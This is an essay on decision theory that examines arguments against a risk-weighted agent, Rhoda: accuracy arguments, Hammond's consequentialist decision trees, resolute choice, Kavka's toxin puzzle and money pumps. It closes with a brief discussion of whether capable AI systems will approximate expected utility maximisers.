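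Pettigrew's other argument does count against Rhoda. It treats the value an agent assigns to an option as an estimate of the utility the option will actually produce. Suppose one bet yields 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and another yields 100 if it lands tails and nothing otherwise. An expected utility maximiser values each bet at 50, and Rhoda values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet will yield 100 and the other nothing. If we measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared errors, the maximiser's total is 50² + 50² = 5,000 and Rhoda's is 75² + 25² = 6,250, so her estimates are less accurate in either case. Pettigrew proves that whenever an agent's estimates depart from expected utility, some set of estimates that fits it is more accurate in every possible state.

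Buchak replies that Rhoda uses the value of 25 to compare the bet with her other options as a means to her ends, not to predict what it will pay. Adding up squared errors also gives equal weight to equally large mistakes about good and bad results, which Rhoda rejects. Buchak concedes that it is a drawback of her theory that Rhoda cannot regard her valuations as accurate estimates in the ordinary sense. But the squared-error argument should persuade only someone who already thinks that valuing a gamble means estimating its payoff. To show that Rhoda is irrational, a defender of expected utility needs an argument that does not assume this. The economist Peter Hammond tried to provide one by considering agents who make several choices in sequence.

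## Does judging options only by consequences commit an agent to expected utility?

Hammond published his argument in 1988, but he had its main idea in 1980. He had already argued that someone who makes several choices in a row needs a transitive ranking of her options. He then realised that the same reasoning, applied to problems that also involve chance, would yield the independence axiom. Rhoda accepts the argument's starting premise, that only consequences matter, but she violates independence.

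### Decision trees

A decision tree is a diagram of a problem that may involve several successive choices. It branches from a single starting point. At some points the agent chooses which branch to follow, and at others chance determines the branch, with known probabilities. Every path ends in an outcome, which Hammond calls a consequence. We describe an agent's behaviour by listing the moves she may make at each point where she has a choice. The list can contain several moves but must contain at least one, since doing nothing also counts as a move wherever it is possible.

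Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, places three conditions on this behaviour. The agent must have some way of behaving in every finite tree built from the outcomes in question, as long as each chance branch has a positive probability. She must be consistent, which means that the moves she may make at any point are the same as if the rest of the tree were a new problem. And she must be consequentialist, which means that if two trees make the same prospects available, the prospects she may end up with are the same in both, whatever the trees' shapes.

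To see how these conditions produce a ranking, suppose an agent may choose X from a menu of X, Y and Z. Now suppose she chooses in two steps, either taking Z at once or moving on to a choice between X and Y. The same three options are available, so X must still be an acceptable result, and she must be free to choose X at the second step. By consistency, she may also choose X when offered only X and Y. An option that is acceptable in a larger menu therefore stays acceptable in a smaller one, a condition known as contraction consistency. And if she may choose Y as well as X from that pair, she may choose either at the second step, so Y is also acceptable from the full menu.

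Transitivity follows. Let "X is at least as good as Y" mean that she may choose X from a menu of just those two. Suppose X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z. She may choose at least one option from the menu of all three. If she may choose Z from that menu, she may also choose Y, and if she may choose Y, she may also choose X. So she may choose X from all three, and by contraction consistency she may also choose it from just X and Z.

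Completeness follows almost automatically, as it does for economists who identify preferences with choices. Someone who cannot compare the army with the priesthood, and may choose either, counts as indifferent between them. But if she may still choose either after a small rise in army pay, then by transitivity she must also be indifferent between an army post at the old pay and one at the new, so she cannot insist on the higher pay.

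The argument for independence uses a decision tree in which the agent has a probability p of reaching a choice between X and Y and otherwise gets Z. Her prospect at the start is a mixture of X and Z if she would choose X, and of Y and Z if she would choose Y. Consistency implies that she may choose X at the later point exactly when she may choose it from X and Y alone. The consequentialist condition implies that she may end up with the mixture containing X exactly when she may choose it in a direct choice between the two mixtures. She must therefore rank the mixtures as she ranks X and Y, which is the independence axiom. The same steps give a version of Savage's sure-thing principle if the branching depends on an event of unknown probability, such as the weather.

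Hammond has good reason to exclude branches with zero probability, since allowing them would require the agent to be indifferent between all options. If she has zero probability of reaching a choice between two options, what she would choose there makes no difference to the overall prospect, so she could choose either. By consistency, she could then choose either when that was the only choice she faced, and the same would hold for any two options.

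These three conditions do not yet commit an agent to expected utility. Suppose someone always takes the prospect with the smallest chance of death, and counts candy bars only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive and obeys independence, so she satisfies all three. Yet she would refuse any chance of death, however small, for an extra candy bar, and no finite utility for death is low enough to represent this. Hammond therefore rules her out with a fourth condition, continuity, on which a gradual change in the probabilities in a tree cannot make an acceptable choice abruptly unacceptable. Anyone who satisfies all four conditions maximises expected utility, though the first three are enough to rule out Rhoda.

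### The Allais choices as a tree

We can turn the Allais choices into trees by splitting the 100 tickets into a group of 89 and a group of 11. If Rhoda draws one of the 89, she gets a fixed prize and makes no choice. If she draws one of the 11, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. In the rich tree the fixed prize is $1 million, and in the poor tree it is nothing. Since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10 and 0.11 × 1/11 = 0.01, her possible plans match the four Allais options.

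| Tree | Fixed prize (89%) | Plan to take the million | Plan to take the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $1m | A: $1m for certain | B: 10% chance of $5m, 89% of $1m, 1% of nothing |
| Poor | nothing | C: 11% chance of $1m, otherwise nothing | D: 10% chance of $5m, otherwise nothing |

Rhoda prefers A to B and D to C, so she plans to take the million in the rich tree and the gamble in the poor one. But if she reaches the choice, the 89% branch is behind her and the two trees are identical from there on. With her earlier utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and her risk function r(p) = p², the million is worth 1 to her and the gamble is worth

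(10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65

so she now prefers the gamble in both trees. In the poor tree this is what she planned. In the rich tree she has to change her plan, and by doing so she ends up with B, which she ranked below A before the draw.

A more cautious person, who would take the million at this point, would keep to her plan in the rich tree and abandon it in the poor one. Anyone who prefers A to B and D to C faces this problem in one of the two trees, because a single preference between the million and the gamble fits only one of the two plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a case like this a "dynamic choice problem", in which each choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly.

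Foresight does not solve Rhoda's problem. If she knows before the draw that she would gamble, she knows that she will end up with B in the rich tree, although she would choose A if offered both directly. She therefore breaks the consequentialist condition, because she ends up with different prospects when the same ones are available. She can satisfy that condition by forcing herself to take the million, but then she breaks consistency, because she would gamble if she faced the same choice on its own.

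### Which probabilities count?

Rhoda considers only sums of money and their probabilities, before the draw and at the later choice, and her judgement changes because the probabilities do. Before the draw in the rich tree, the loss of certainty outweighs a 10% chance of $5 million, as it did in the original choice between A and B. If she reaches the choice, the gamble lowers her chance of at least $1 million to about 91%, but it gives her that same chance of $5 million. The principle that only outcomes and their probabilities matter does not determine whether she should use the probabilities from the start of the tree or those she has now. Someone who maximises expected utility does not need to decide between them, because both lead to the same choice.

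Hammond thinks the current probabilities are the obvious ones to use. He told Mongin (2019), in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, that the consistency condition is almost a tautology, because an agent's earlier plan is irrelevant by the time she has to act, so she does whatever she would do with the problem that remains. On his account, the consequentialist condition contributes by far the most to the argument, and he named the approach after it.

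Edward McClennen (1990) argues in *Consequentialist constructions* that Hammond's principle combines several separate demands. An agent who must choose a complete plan at the outset should judge each plan by the prospect it gives her. She should end up with the same prospects whether she chooses a plan or decides step by step, and she should carry out the plan she judged best. Finally, she should choose at each later point as if the rest of the tree were a new problem, which McClennen calls separability. If Rhoda takes the million in the rich tree because she planned to, she violates only separability. She has still judged each plan only by its possible outcomes and their probabilities.

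McClennen's analysis shows that separability is a further commitment that someone who cares only about outcomes need not accept. One of Hammond's two objections to giving it up is that if a choice late in a tree may differ from the same choice on its own, this should be possible in trees without chance too. The two-step menus would then no longer show that an agent needs a ranking, yet McClennen and the economist Mark Machina, who also rejects Hammond's premises, both assume that she has one. The objection is fair, but it means only that they need another argument for a ranking.

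Hammond's other objection is harder to answer. Every choice comes in the middle of some larger decision tree, so if the past matters, an agent needs to know how much of it to take into account. Suppose Rhoda reaches the choice between the million and the gamble but has forgotten whether the other 89 tickets paid a million or nothing. She can still decide if separability holds, but otherwise she may have to find out what she would have won with a ticket she did not draw.

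### Risks that came to nothing

Machina accepts that such risks can matter. In a 1989 article, he argued that for an agent who breaks independence, a risk she has already run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but is still relevant, just as an earlier meal affects what one wants for supper. On this view, Rhoda continues to compare the whole prospects A and B at the later choice, with their original probabilities. She still prefers A, so she takes the million and isn't tempted to do otherwise.

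Machina's best-known example is a mother who has one treat that she cannot divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. She tosses, and Abigail wins. If the mother had to treat the rest of the decision tree as a new problem, she would face the same choice as before and want to toss again. But surely she may give the treat to Abigail because Abigail won the toss.

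In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson replies that the mother evidently cares about fairness. If so, Abigail getting the treat through a fair toss is a different outcome from her getting it without one. Once we distinguish these outcomes, the mother can reach the right decision by considering only what is still ahead of her. Hammond likewise suggests counting equity among the consequences, though how much an outcome may include is a separate dispute.

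The example does not help Rhoda much. The mother can say that the toss added something of value to the result, namely fairness. But Rhoda cares only about money, so if she says that the risk she ran still matters, she cannot name anything she wants that it affects.

Unrealised branches can also matter because of what other people would have done. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, describes an argument with a friend called Barbara. You have decided to leave the room. You slam the door if you think Barbara would have shouted at you had you stayed, and leave calmly if you think she would have kept her voice down. Barbara doesn't shout in either case. You are therefore judging your options by their consequences if and only if those consequences include what Barbara would have done, as well as what happens.

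Perea mainly studies two versions of consequentialism in dynamic games, which are like decision trees in which several people move. A player satisfies the preference-based version if her ranking of two strategies depends only on the probabilities of the consequences they would bring, given her beliefs about the other players. She satisfies the utility-based version if she also has a utility for each consequence and ranks her strategies by expected utility. The utility-based version implies the preference-based version, but Perea constructs a game for three players, who do not see all of each other's moves, in which one player satisfies only the preference-based version. The strength of that player's preference for x over y, plus that for y over z, may differ from that for x over z, whereas differences in utility must add up.

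If the consequences include only what happens, the two versions coincide in games where the player has only two strategies, games where everyone observes all past moves, and two-player games where both players remember what they did and knew. But in proving this, Perea assumes that no strategy is dominated and that the player's preferences already fit a looser form of expected utility, which assigns utilities to combinations of strategies. Rhoda satisfies the preference-based version, but her preferences don't fit even the looser form, so the proof does not apply to her.

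### Resolute choice

McClennen's own solution for agents like Rhoda is resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan because one adopted it, even if one would otherwise choose differently. Before the draw in the rich tree, a resolute Rhoda decides to take the million, and she takes it if she reaches the choice. She would have gambled if she had faced the same two options without a plan. By being resolute, she gets A, which she preferred when she made the plan, rather than the B she would get by following her later preference.

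The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar case for keeping agreements in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. Suppose you and another person have agreed to do each other a favour, and each of you must keep or break the agreement without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the utilities, with yours first.

| | The other person keeps it | The other person breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| You keep it | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
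| You break it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Breaking the agreement gets you 4 instead of 3 if the other person keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if they break it. Each of you does better by breaking it, whatever the other does, but if you both break it you get 1 each, whereas you would get 3 each if you both kept it.

Gauthier called someone who always takes the better payoff a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser instead keeps agreements with people she expects to keep them too, and breaks them with everyone else. She adopts this disposition because it benefits her, and has no special concern for others. If people could read each other's dispositions perfectly, two constrained maximisers would get 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser would never get more than 1.

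People are not so easy to read, so Gauthier considered imperfect recognition as well. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other 80% of the time and keep the agreement, and otherwise both break it. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she wrongly trusts the other 20% of the time. The expected utilities from a meeting with a random person are then

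constrained: 0.5 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.7

straightforward: 0.5 × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3

and it pays to be constrained. If recognition works only 60% of the time and misplaced trust rises to 40%, the figures become 1.4 and 1.6, and it pays to be straightforward.

However, the calculation is about dispositions, and a constrained maximiser also has to act on her disposition. Suppose the other person has already kept her side of the agreement. You now get 4 by breaking it and only 3 by keeping it. Your disposition has already benefited you by making her willing to trust you, and keeping your word will not add to that benefit. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to do what it requires. Many critics accept the calculation but deny that an act is rational just because it was rational to adopt the disposition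 that requires it.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka devised a case in 1983 that separates the benefit of having an intention from the benefit of acting on it. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you qualify, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning, and you are then free to change your mind.

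By the afternoon, you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink it, and it is hard to see how you can intend to do something you expect not to do. The puzzle grew out of Kavka's work on nuclear deterrence. A government may want to intend to retaliate because the intention prevents an attack, even though retaliating would be pointless after an attack.

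Suppose the million is worth 100 to you and the illness is worth −5. Intending to drink and then drinking gives you 95, and never forming the intention gives you 0. Intending to drink and then pouring the toxin away would give you 100, but you can't adopt that as a plan, because if you plan to pour it away, you don't intend to drink it. The best plan open to you tonight therefore includes drinking. Yet tomorrow afternoon, with the money already in your account, drinking will give you 95 and pouring the toxin away will give you 100.

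Gauthier concluded that you should drink. Under his later test, it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves you better off than you would have been without the plan. Drinking passes because you end up with 95 rather than 0. Keeping an agreement with a fellow constrained maximiser also passes, because you get 3 rather than 1. Carrying out a threat that has failed does not pass, because you would have been better off never making it.

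The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that Gauthier's test makes the wrong comparison. Tomorrow afternoon, you cannot choose never to have made the plan, so it does not matter that you would have been worse off without it. You can only drink or not drink, and drinking is worse. This seems right for the toxin. Many people who would pour the toxin away would still keep an agreement with someone who had already done her part, but probably because they think they owe it to her. That reason does not depend on the benefits of a disposition, and it does not apply to drinking the toxin. It does not apply to Rhoda either, since she made her plan alone and nobody else relies on it.

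### The case against resolute choice

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes six ways a person might be resolute and rejects all of them as defences of agents who break the axioms.

| Approach | What happens when she adopts a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | She follows the plan even if she prefers not to | Her preferences cover everything she cares about, so she acts against her own ends |
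| Revision | She changes her preferences to fit the plan | If she has to change her preferences to avoid trouble, the original ones seem irrational |
| Constraint | She can no longer depart from the plan | People can still break plans they have adopted |
| Second-order | A higher-level preference for steadfastness makes her follow the plan | This preference should already count among her overall preferences |
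| Fine-grained | She cares about keeping to the plan, so this becomes part of the outcome | The mere fact that she once adopted a plan gives her no reason to keep to it |
| Conservative | She follows the plan unless she prefers not to | It does not help anyone who prefers to depart from the plan |

Gustafsson has a further objection to revision and constraint. Homer's Odysseus had two different options, to sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or to sail past them untied. Similarly, if Rhoda can revise her preferences or constrain her later choices before the draw, we should add this as an option at the start of her tree. We could then attach a penalty large enough to make it a bad choice, which would leave her with the original problem.

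The case against revision is not conclusive. Rhoda could come to prefer the million at this one point in the rich tree and keep the attitude to risk that made her prefer A. It is not obvious that this would mean giving up the preferences her critics call irrational. But she would still need the ability to change a preference at will, and if the change would leave her worse off by more than A's small advantage over B, she would do better not to make it.

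The objection to the counter-preferential approach matters most because this approach fits the definition of resolute choice most directly. Elsewhere in his case for the axioms, Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. This is essentially the separability that McClennen rejects, so the assumption cannot settle their dispute. But the objection has some force without that assumption. If Rhoda takes the million, she gives up a gamble that she prefers after considering everything she cares about, and it is hard to say which of her ends this serves. Someone who values being true to her plans would have an answer, but for such a person keeping the plan is part of the outcome. Rhoda values only money, so the more natural course for her is to follow her later preference and accept that she will get B in the rich tree.

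### Predictable regret

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, tries to explain what is wrong with accepting B. He uses an example that Savage gave after making the Allais choices himself and deciding they were a mistake. A man is buying a car for $2,134.56. With a radio it would cost $2,228.41, and the difference seems small compared with the price of the car. Then he thinks that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio, and he realises he was about to make an error.

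Hammond calls a result predictably regrettable if it comes from a mistake that the agent could have recognised in advance. Losing a sensible bet does not count, and neither does the unpleasant feeling that some theorists include in the outcomes. In any set of available prospects, at least one must not be regrettable. Hammond calls an agent's preferences between pairs of prospects prerational if some way of behaving leads, from each point in every finite decision tree, to exactly those prospects available from there that are not regrettable. He proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and obey both independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. As in 1988, he also needs continuity to derive expected utility, and further conditions when the probabilities are unknown.

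In this version, agents may revise their plans as often as they like. Only the moves they actually make count, and each move follows from their latest plan for the rest of the tree, so their behaviour is consistent by construction. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a rational person should be able to avoid regrettable results from every point in the tree, rather than on the assumption that she sticks to her plans.

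Rhoda cannot do this in the rich tree. Judged from the start, ending up with B is regrettable because A was available. Judged from the later choice, taking the million is regrettable because the gamble is available. Whatever she chooses there, she ranks the result below another from one of the two points, and she can foresee this before she draws a ticket.

The comparison with the car buyer is less damaging to Rhoda than it looks. The radio gives him the same music and costs him the same $93.85 whether or not he buys a car that day, so the price of the car should not affect his decision. But Rhoda thinks that what happens on the other tickets affects how much the gamble's risk matters, because in the rich tree taking the gamble means giving up a certainty. Anyone who says she is making the buyer's mistake is assuming that the other tickets are as irrelevant as the price of the car, which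 is what independence requires.

One can also dispute whether A was ever available to her. Hammond counts a prospect as available if any series of moves leads to it, even one the agent knows she will not make. But if Rhoda has foresight, she knows she will gamble given the chance, so she may regard B as the only prospect available to her in the rich tree. She can regret having preferences that make A unavailable, but she has not overlooked a better move.

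The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whose proposal Hammond discusses, suggests calling a person's behaviour irrational if she would want to change it after seeing an analysis of her choices. By this test, Savage's original choices were irrational, because he withdrew them on reflection. Someone who works through both trees and still chooses A and D would not be irrational. Hammond objects that the test lets people reject any axiom they would regret following. That is a problem if the aim is a single standard for everyone, but at least the test counts conduct as irrational only if the person herself would want to change it.

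When Rhoda changes her mind in the rich tree, she ends up with B, which pays more than A on ten of the 100 tickets, the same on 89 and less on only one. Changing her mind therefore does not guarantee a loss. Her critics would have a stronger case if they could find a tree in which her preferences leave her worse off on every ticket.

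## Will an agent that does not maximise expected utility lose by its own standards?

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves a person worse off by her own preferences, even though those preferences allow each trade. If Rhoda's critics could construct one for her, they could point to the money she would lose and need not rely on independence alone. The first money pumps, however, were constructed for people whose preferences form a cycle.

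### Three posts and a dean

*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) discusses a 1955 example from Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, in which a man chooses between three university posts. Post A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The man prefers A to B and B to C, because a higher rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank.

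Suppose he holds C and would pay at least a few dollars to swap any post for one he prefers. The dean offers him B for $1, and he accepts. The dean then offers him A for $1, and finally C for $1. If he accepts these offers too, he is back in the post he started with and has $3 less.

No utility function fits his preferences, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone can have circular preferences like these without being confused. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar. She prefers one lump to two, and two to three, to keep her intake down. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three lumps to one.

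### Seeing the trades coming

The man loses his money because he treats each trade as if it were his only one. Gustafsson calls this myopic choice. But cheating someone who does not know which offers are coming proves little about his preferences, since a well-informed swindler can cheat anybody. A convincing money pump must work on a person who knows about all the offers in advance. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that such a person may see that the dean is draining his money and refuse to trade.

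He can do even better by using backward induction, which means predicting his last choice and using that prediction to make the one before. If he swapped B for A, he would then pay to swap A for C, and he would rather keep B than end up with C. So he buys B for $1, which he is glad to pay, and refuses the next offer.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) shows that a persistent exploiter can defeat this strategy. There are three rounds, and if the man refuses an offer, the dean repeats it in the next round. In the last round he will accept, because the dean always offers him a post he prefers to the one he holds. Suppose he still holds C in the second round. If he accepts B, he will go on to A, and if he refuses, he will end up with B. He prefers A, so he accepts. For similar reasons, he would also accept if he held B. In the first round, accepting will therefore take him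 to B, A and back to C, for $3, while refusing will take him to B and then A, for $2. He prefers C to A even if it costs an extra dollar, so he accepts and pays $3 to return to C.

To reason like this, he must trust himself to choose rationally everywhere in the tree, including at points he could reach only by making a mistake. Suppose he suspects that if he bought B in the first round, he would foolishly refuse both of the remaining offers. He would then compare B for $1 with A for $2 and refuse the first offer. His suspicion is coherent, because buying B would be a mistake in that case, and someone who has made one mistake may well make another.

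Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* avoids the need for such predictions. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry for her vanilla, then chocolate for her strawberry, then vanilla for her chocolate, charging a little money each time. Each trade gives her a flavour she prefers to the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other offers. She therefore accepts all three and ends up with the same three pints but less money. This works only if her tastes don't depend on how much ice cream she already has, and if accepting one offer doesn't affect whether she accepts the others. It also requires goods that come in units and that one person can hold several of at once, so it would not work with university posts.

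### Paying to keep what one has

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a scheme that requires much less trust in oneself. The man again holds C. The dean has three offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to keep C | He has C and $1 less | He expects to end up with A | Accept |
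| 2. Swap C for A | He has A | He expects to end up with B | Accept |
| 3. Swap C for B | He has B | He keeps C | Accept |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom up. The man pays $1 for a post he already has and could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

We can show that he must pay without assuming that he would stay rational after a mistake. Suppose it is rational to refuse the first offer. He then reaches the second offer still trusting himself to choose rationally. If it were rational to refuse that one as well, he would reach the third still choosing rationally, and would take B. But he prefers A to B, so refusing the second offer is not rational, and he would take A. Since he would rather pay $1 for C than have A, refusing the first offer was not rational either. If he would always pay one more cent to act on each of his preferences, he would lose over a million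 dollars in a longer version of the scheme.

A myopic person escapes this pump. He refuses to pay for what he has, refuses A because he prefers C, and then takes B. To exploit someone, the dean must therefore know how that person reasons. Gustafsson's "A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated" (*Mind*, April 2025) presents a pump meant to work on myopic people and two other kinds of reasoner. A naive chooser follows whichever plan looks best now, without asking whether he will stick to it. A minimally sophisticated one looks ahead, but counts on himself to choose rationally only at points he can reach without a mistake. If the pump works on all three, nobody can escape it by switching from one of these ways of reasoning to another.

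### Paying not to know

A recent argument applies to people like Rhoda, whose preferences aren't circular. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider a person who dislikes betting when she doesn't know the chances. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds them in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball from each. She would rather win $100 if the known urn's ball is red than if the unknown urn's ball is red, and likewise for black. No probabilities fit both preferences, because red and black from the unknown urn would each need a probability below one half. Daniel Ellsberg, who made such choices famous in 1961, denied that they amounted to "throwing away utility".

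Suppose she will learn whether the two balls match in colour. If they match, a bet on either colour pays the same with either urn. If they differ, a bet on one colour from the known urn pays the same as a bet on the other colour from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for red would then amount to preferring the unknown urn for black, which reverses her original preference about black. If she does not prefer the known urn for red, she has lost her original preference about red. So for at least one colour, she can foresee that her preference for the known urn will not survive, whatever she learns.

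Suppose the colour is red. She holds a ticket for red from the known urn, on which she owes a fee of $1. She can pay a second dollar to keep the ticket without learning whether the balls match. Otherwise, she will learn whether they match and may then exchange her ticket for one on the unknown urn, which carries no fee. She would make the exchange in either case, since she would no longer prefer the known urn and would save a dollar. So if she refuses to pay, she will end up with the ticket on the unknown urn. If she dislikes that ticket enough, she pays the second dollar, although she could have kept her original ticket without paying it by refusing both the offer and the exchange.

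Rhoda also loses money in the same construction. From the start of the rich tree, she preferred A, a certain $1 million, to B, which pays $1 million on 89 tickets and a gamble on the other 11. Suppose she holds A less $1, so that she will receive $999,999 on any ticket. She can pay another $1 now to fix her payoff at $999,998. Otherwise, she will learn which group her ticket is in and may then exchange what she holds for B. She will exchange in either case. If her ticket is one of the 89, B pays the full $1 million, and if it is one of the 11, the gamble is now worth about 1.65 to her and the money only about 1. So if she refuses to pay, she will end up with B, which she values at 0.9901 before she knows her group. She values $999,998 at almost exactly 1, so she pays. If she had refused every offer, she would have been $1 richer whichever of the 100 tickets she had.

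An expected utility maximiser would never pay for this reason, because if she prefers A now, she cannot foresee that she will stop preferring it whatever she learns. Elga and Gustafsson do not rely on the sure-thing principle, which many defenders of ambiguity aversion reject, but they assume that the agent can rank all her options before and after the news, that her tastes stay the same, and that she ignores possibilities her evidence has ruled out. Machina would reject the last assumption for Rhoda, since he thinks the risks she has already run still matter. A resolute Rhoda would also avoid the loss, by refusing both to pay and to exchange.

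### A fault or only a risk?

Few people will ever meet an exploiter like the dean. If cyclic preferences were a fault only because someone might exploit them, a person surrounded by honest people would have no reason to give them up. David Lewis answered this worry for the Dutch book, a similar argument about beliefs. In that argument, a bookmaker sells someone a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Lewis admitted, in a passage Levy quotes, that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", but he thought that anyone who would accept such bets had contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, and that this was irrational with or without a bookmaker.

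It is harder to find a contradiction in cyclic preferences. The man with the three posts contradicts himself only if preferring A to B and B to C commits him to preferring A to C, and whether it does is in dispute. It is also not enough to say that he ends up with a post he likes less than another available one, since that is true of all three. Gustafsson turned this into a separate argument in 2013 that doesn't involve the dean or any trades. If the man must choose from all three posts at once, he will prefer another post to whichever one he takes.

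Levy replies that preferences between pairs do not determine what someone prefers when there are three options. He borrows Broome's example of Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than climb in the Alps, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But he would rather climb than stay at home, because staying at home when he could climb would seem cowardly. If he is offered all three, Maurice can choose Rome, which will seem cultured, and be perfectly content.

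Someone might reply that Maurice's preferences are not cyclic, because staying at home when he could have climbed is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Levy accepts that this reply cannot work in every case, because otherwise nobody could have cyclic preferences. He argues that even a person who must treat an option as equivalent whichever single alternative it is paired with may see it differently when both alternatives are available. This is less convincing, because if it does not matter which alternative is available, Levy needs to explain why it should matter that both are.

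The argument therefore depends on the money more than it seems to. The man pays for C when he could have had C for free, so his result is worse in one respect and better in none. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou agrees that this would be irrational. But she argues in *Choosing Well* (2023), which Thoma discusses in *Preferences* (2024), that a rational person can keep her cyclic preferences and avoid such results by sometimes choosing against them. Her main example is a man who gets money each time he turns up a device that causes him pain. He always prefers the next setting to the present one, but he prefers the first setting, with no pain and no money, to the last, with a fortune and torturous pain. Andreou thinks he should judge the whole series by whether it leaves him in a good or a terrible situation, and stop in time.

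Thoma thinks that we can derive this advice from preferences alone, if we apply them to whole series of choices. Suppose one option "beats" another when the agent prefers it. The rule she describes excludes an option if some other option beats it and also beats everything it beats. Having C and $1 less is excluded, because C beats it and, like it, beats A. A, B and C are all allowed, because each beats a post that the one preferred to it does not. The man may therefore end up with any of the three posts, but he may not pay to end up with the one he started with.

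To follow this advice, he must turn down an offer that he would prefer to accept, which Gustafsson regards as acting against one's own ends. Thoma's view of preferences suggests a reply. She argues that people usually form preferences between options at the end of deliberation, and that these preferences can misrepresent what they care about. If so, acting against a preference may serve a person's ends. But someone who discovers that his preferences are misleading in this way also has a reason to change them, which is close to what the money-pump argument was meant to show.

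One can also doubt that the man could ever have kept C for free, since he can't force his later self to refuse the other offers. One can doubt for the same reason that A was available to Rhoda. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies that the argument is directed at the man's preferences, which are what prevent him from keeping C for free. The same reply can be made against Rhoda, and it has some force. A parent who would pay a ransom can also be exploited, but she gets her child back, whereas Rhoda's dollar only protects her from her own later choice.

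Still, if Rhoda's attitude to risk is reasonable in itself, her defender can accept that it costs her a dollar in this tree but deny that it is irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz set aside whether exploitability proves irrationality, and Elga and Gustafsson say that the many objections to this inference would need answers. The pump therefore adds to the case against Rhoda, but it doesn't replace the argument about whether the tickets she did not draw should matter to her.

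### Will capable machines avoid the pump?

Even if exploitability does not prove irrationality, it might help to predict what agents will do. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that if we cannot catch a very capable machine defeating its own purposes, we should expect it to look, at least approximately, like an expected utility maximiser. It may still make mistakes, because perfect coherence takes too much computation, but these may be too subtle for humans to notice.

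Yudkowsky presents his examples as illustrations, not proofs. In one, a version of the Allais choices, someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers the gamble when a coin toss halves both chances. If she loses the toss she gets nothing, and if she wins she gets whichever option a switch is set to. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move the switch from the certain million to the gamble. If she wins the toss, she pays another penny to move it back. However the coin lands, she would have done better to leave the switch alone. But if she foresaw that she would move it back, she would not pay the first penny.

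In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) divides the prediction into three claims and rejects them all. The first is that there is a money pump for every axiom of expected utility theory. Nobody has found one for continuity, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that there is one for completeness when the agent is artificial.

The prediction also requires that capable agents will avoid being exploitable. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent, but Bales points out that an exploitable system loses nothing if no one exploits it. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In practice, people who exploit others mostly use lies, force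 or better information, and orderly preferences give no protection against these. A developer might improve a system more by helping it understand financial markets than by making its preferences orderly.

A system with cyclic preferences also might not want a successor with transitive ones. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could build a successor that keeps the first two preferences but prefers A to C. The successor would pay to exchange C for A, which the original system would regard as spending money to get something worse.

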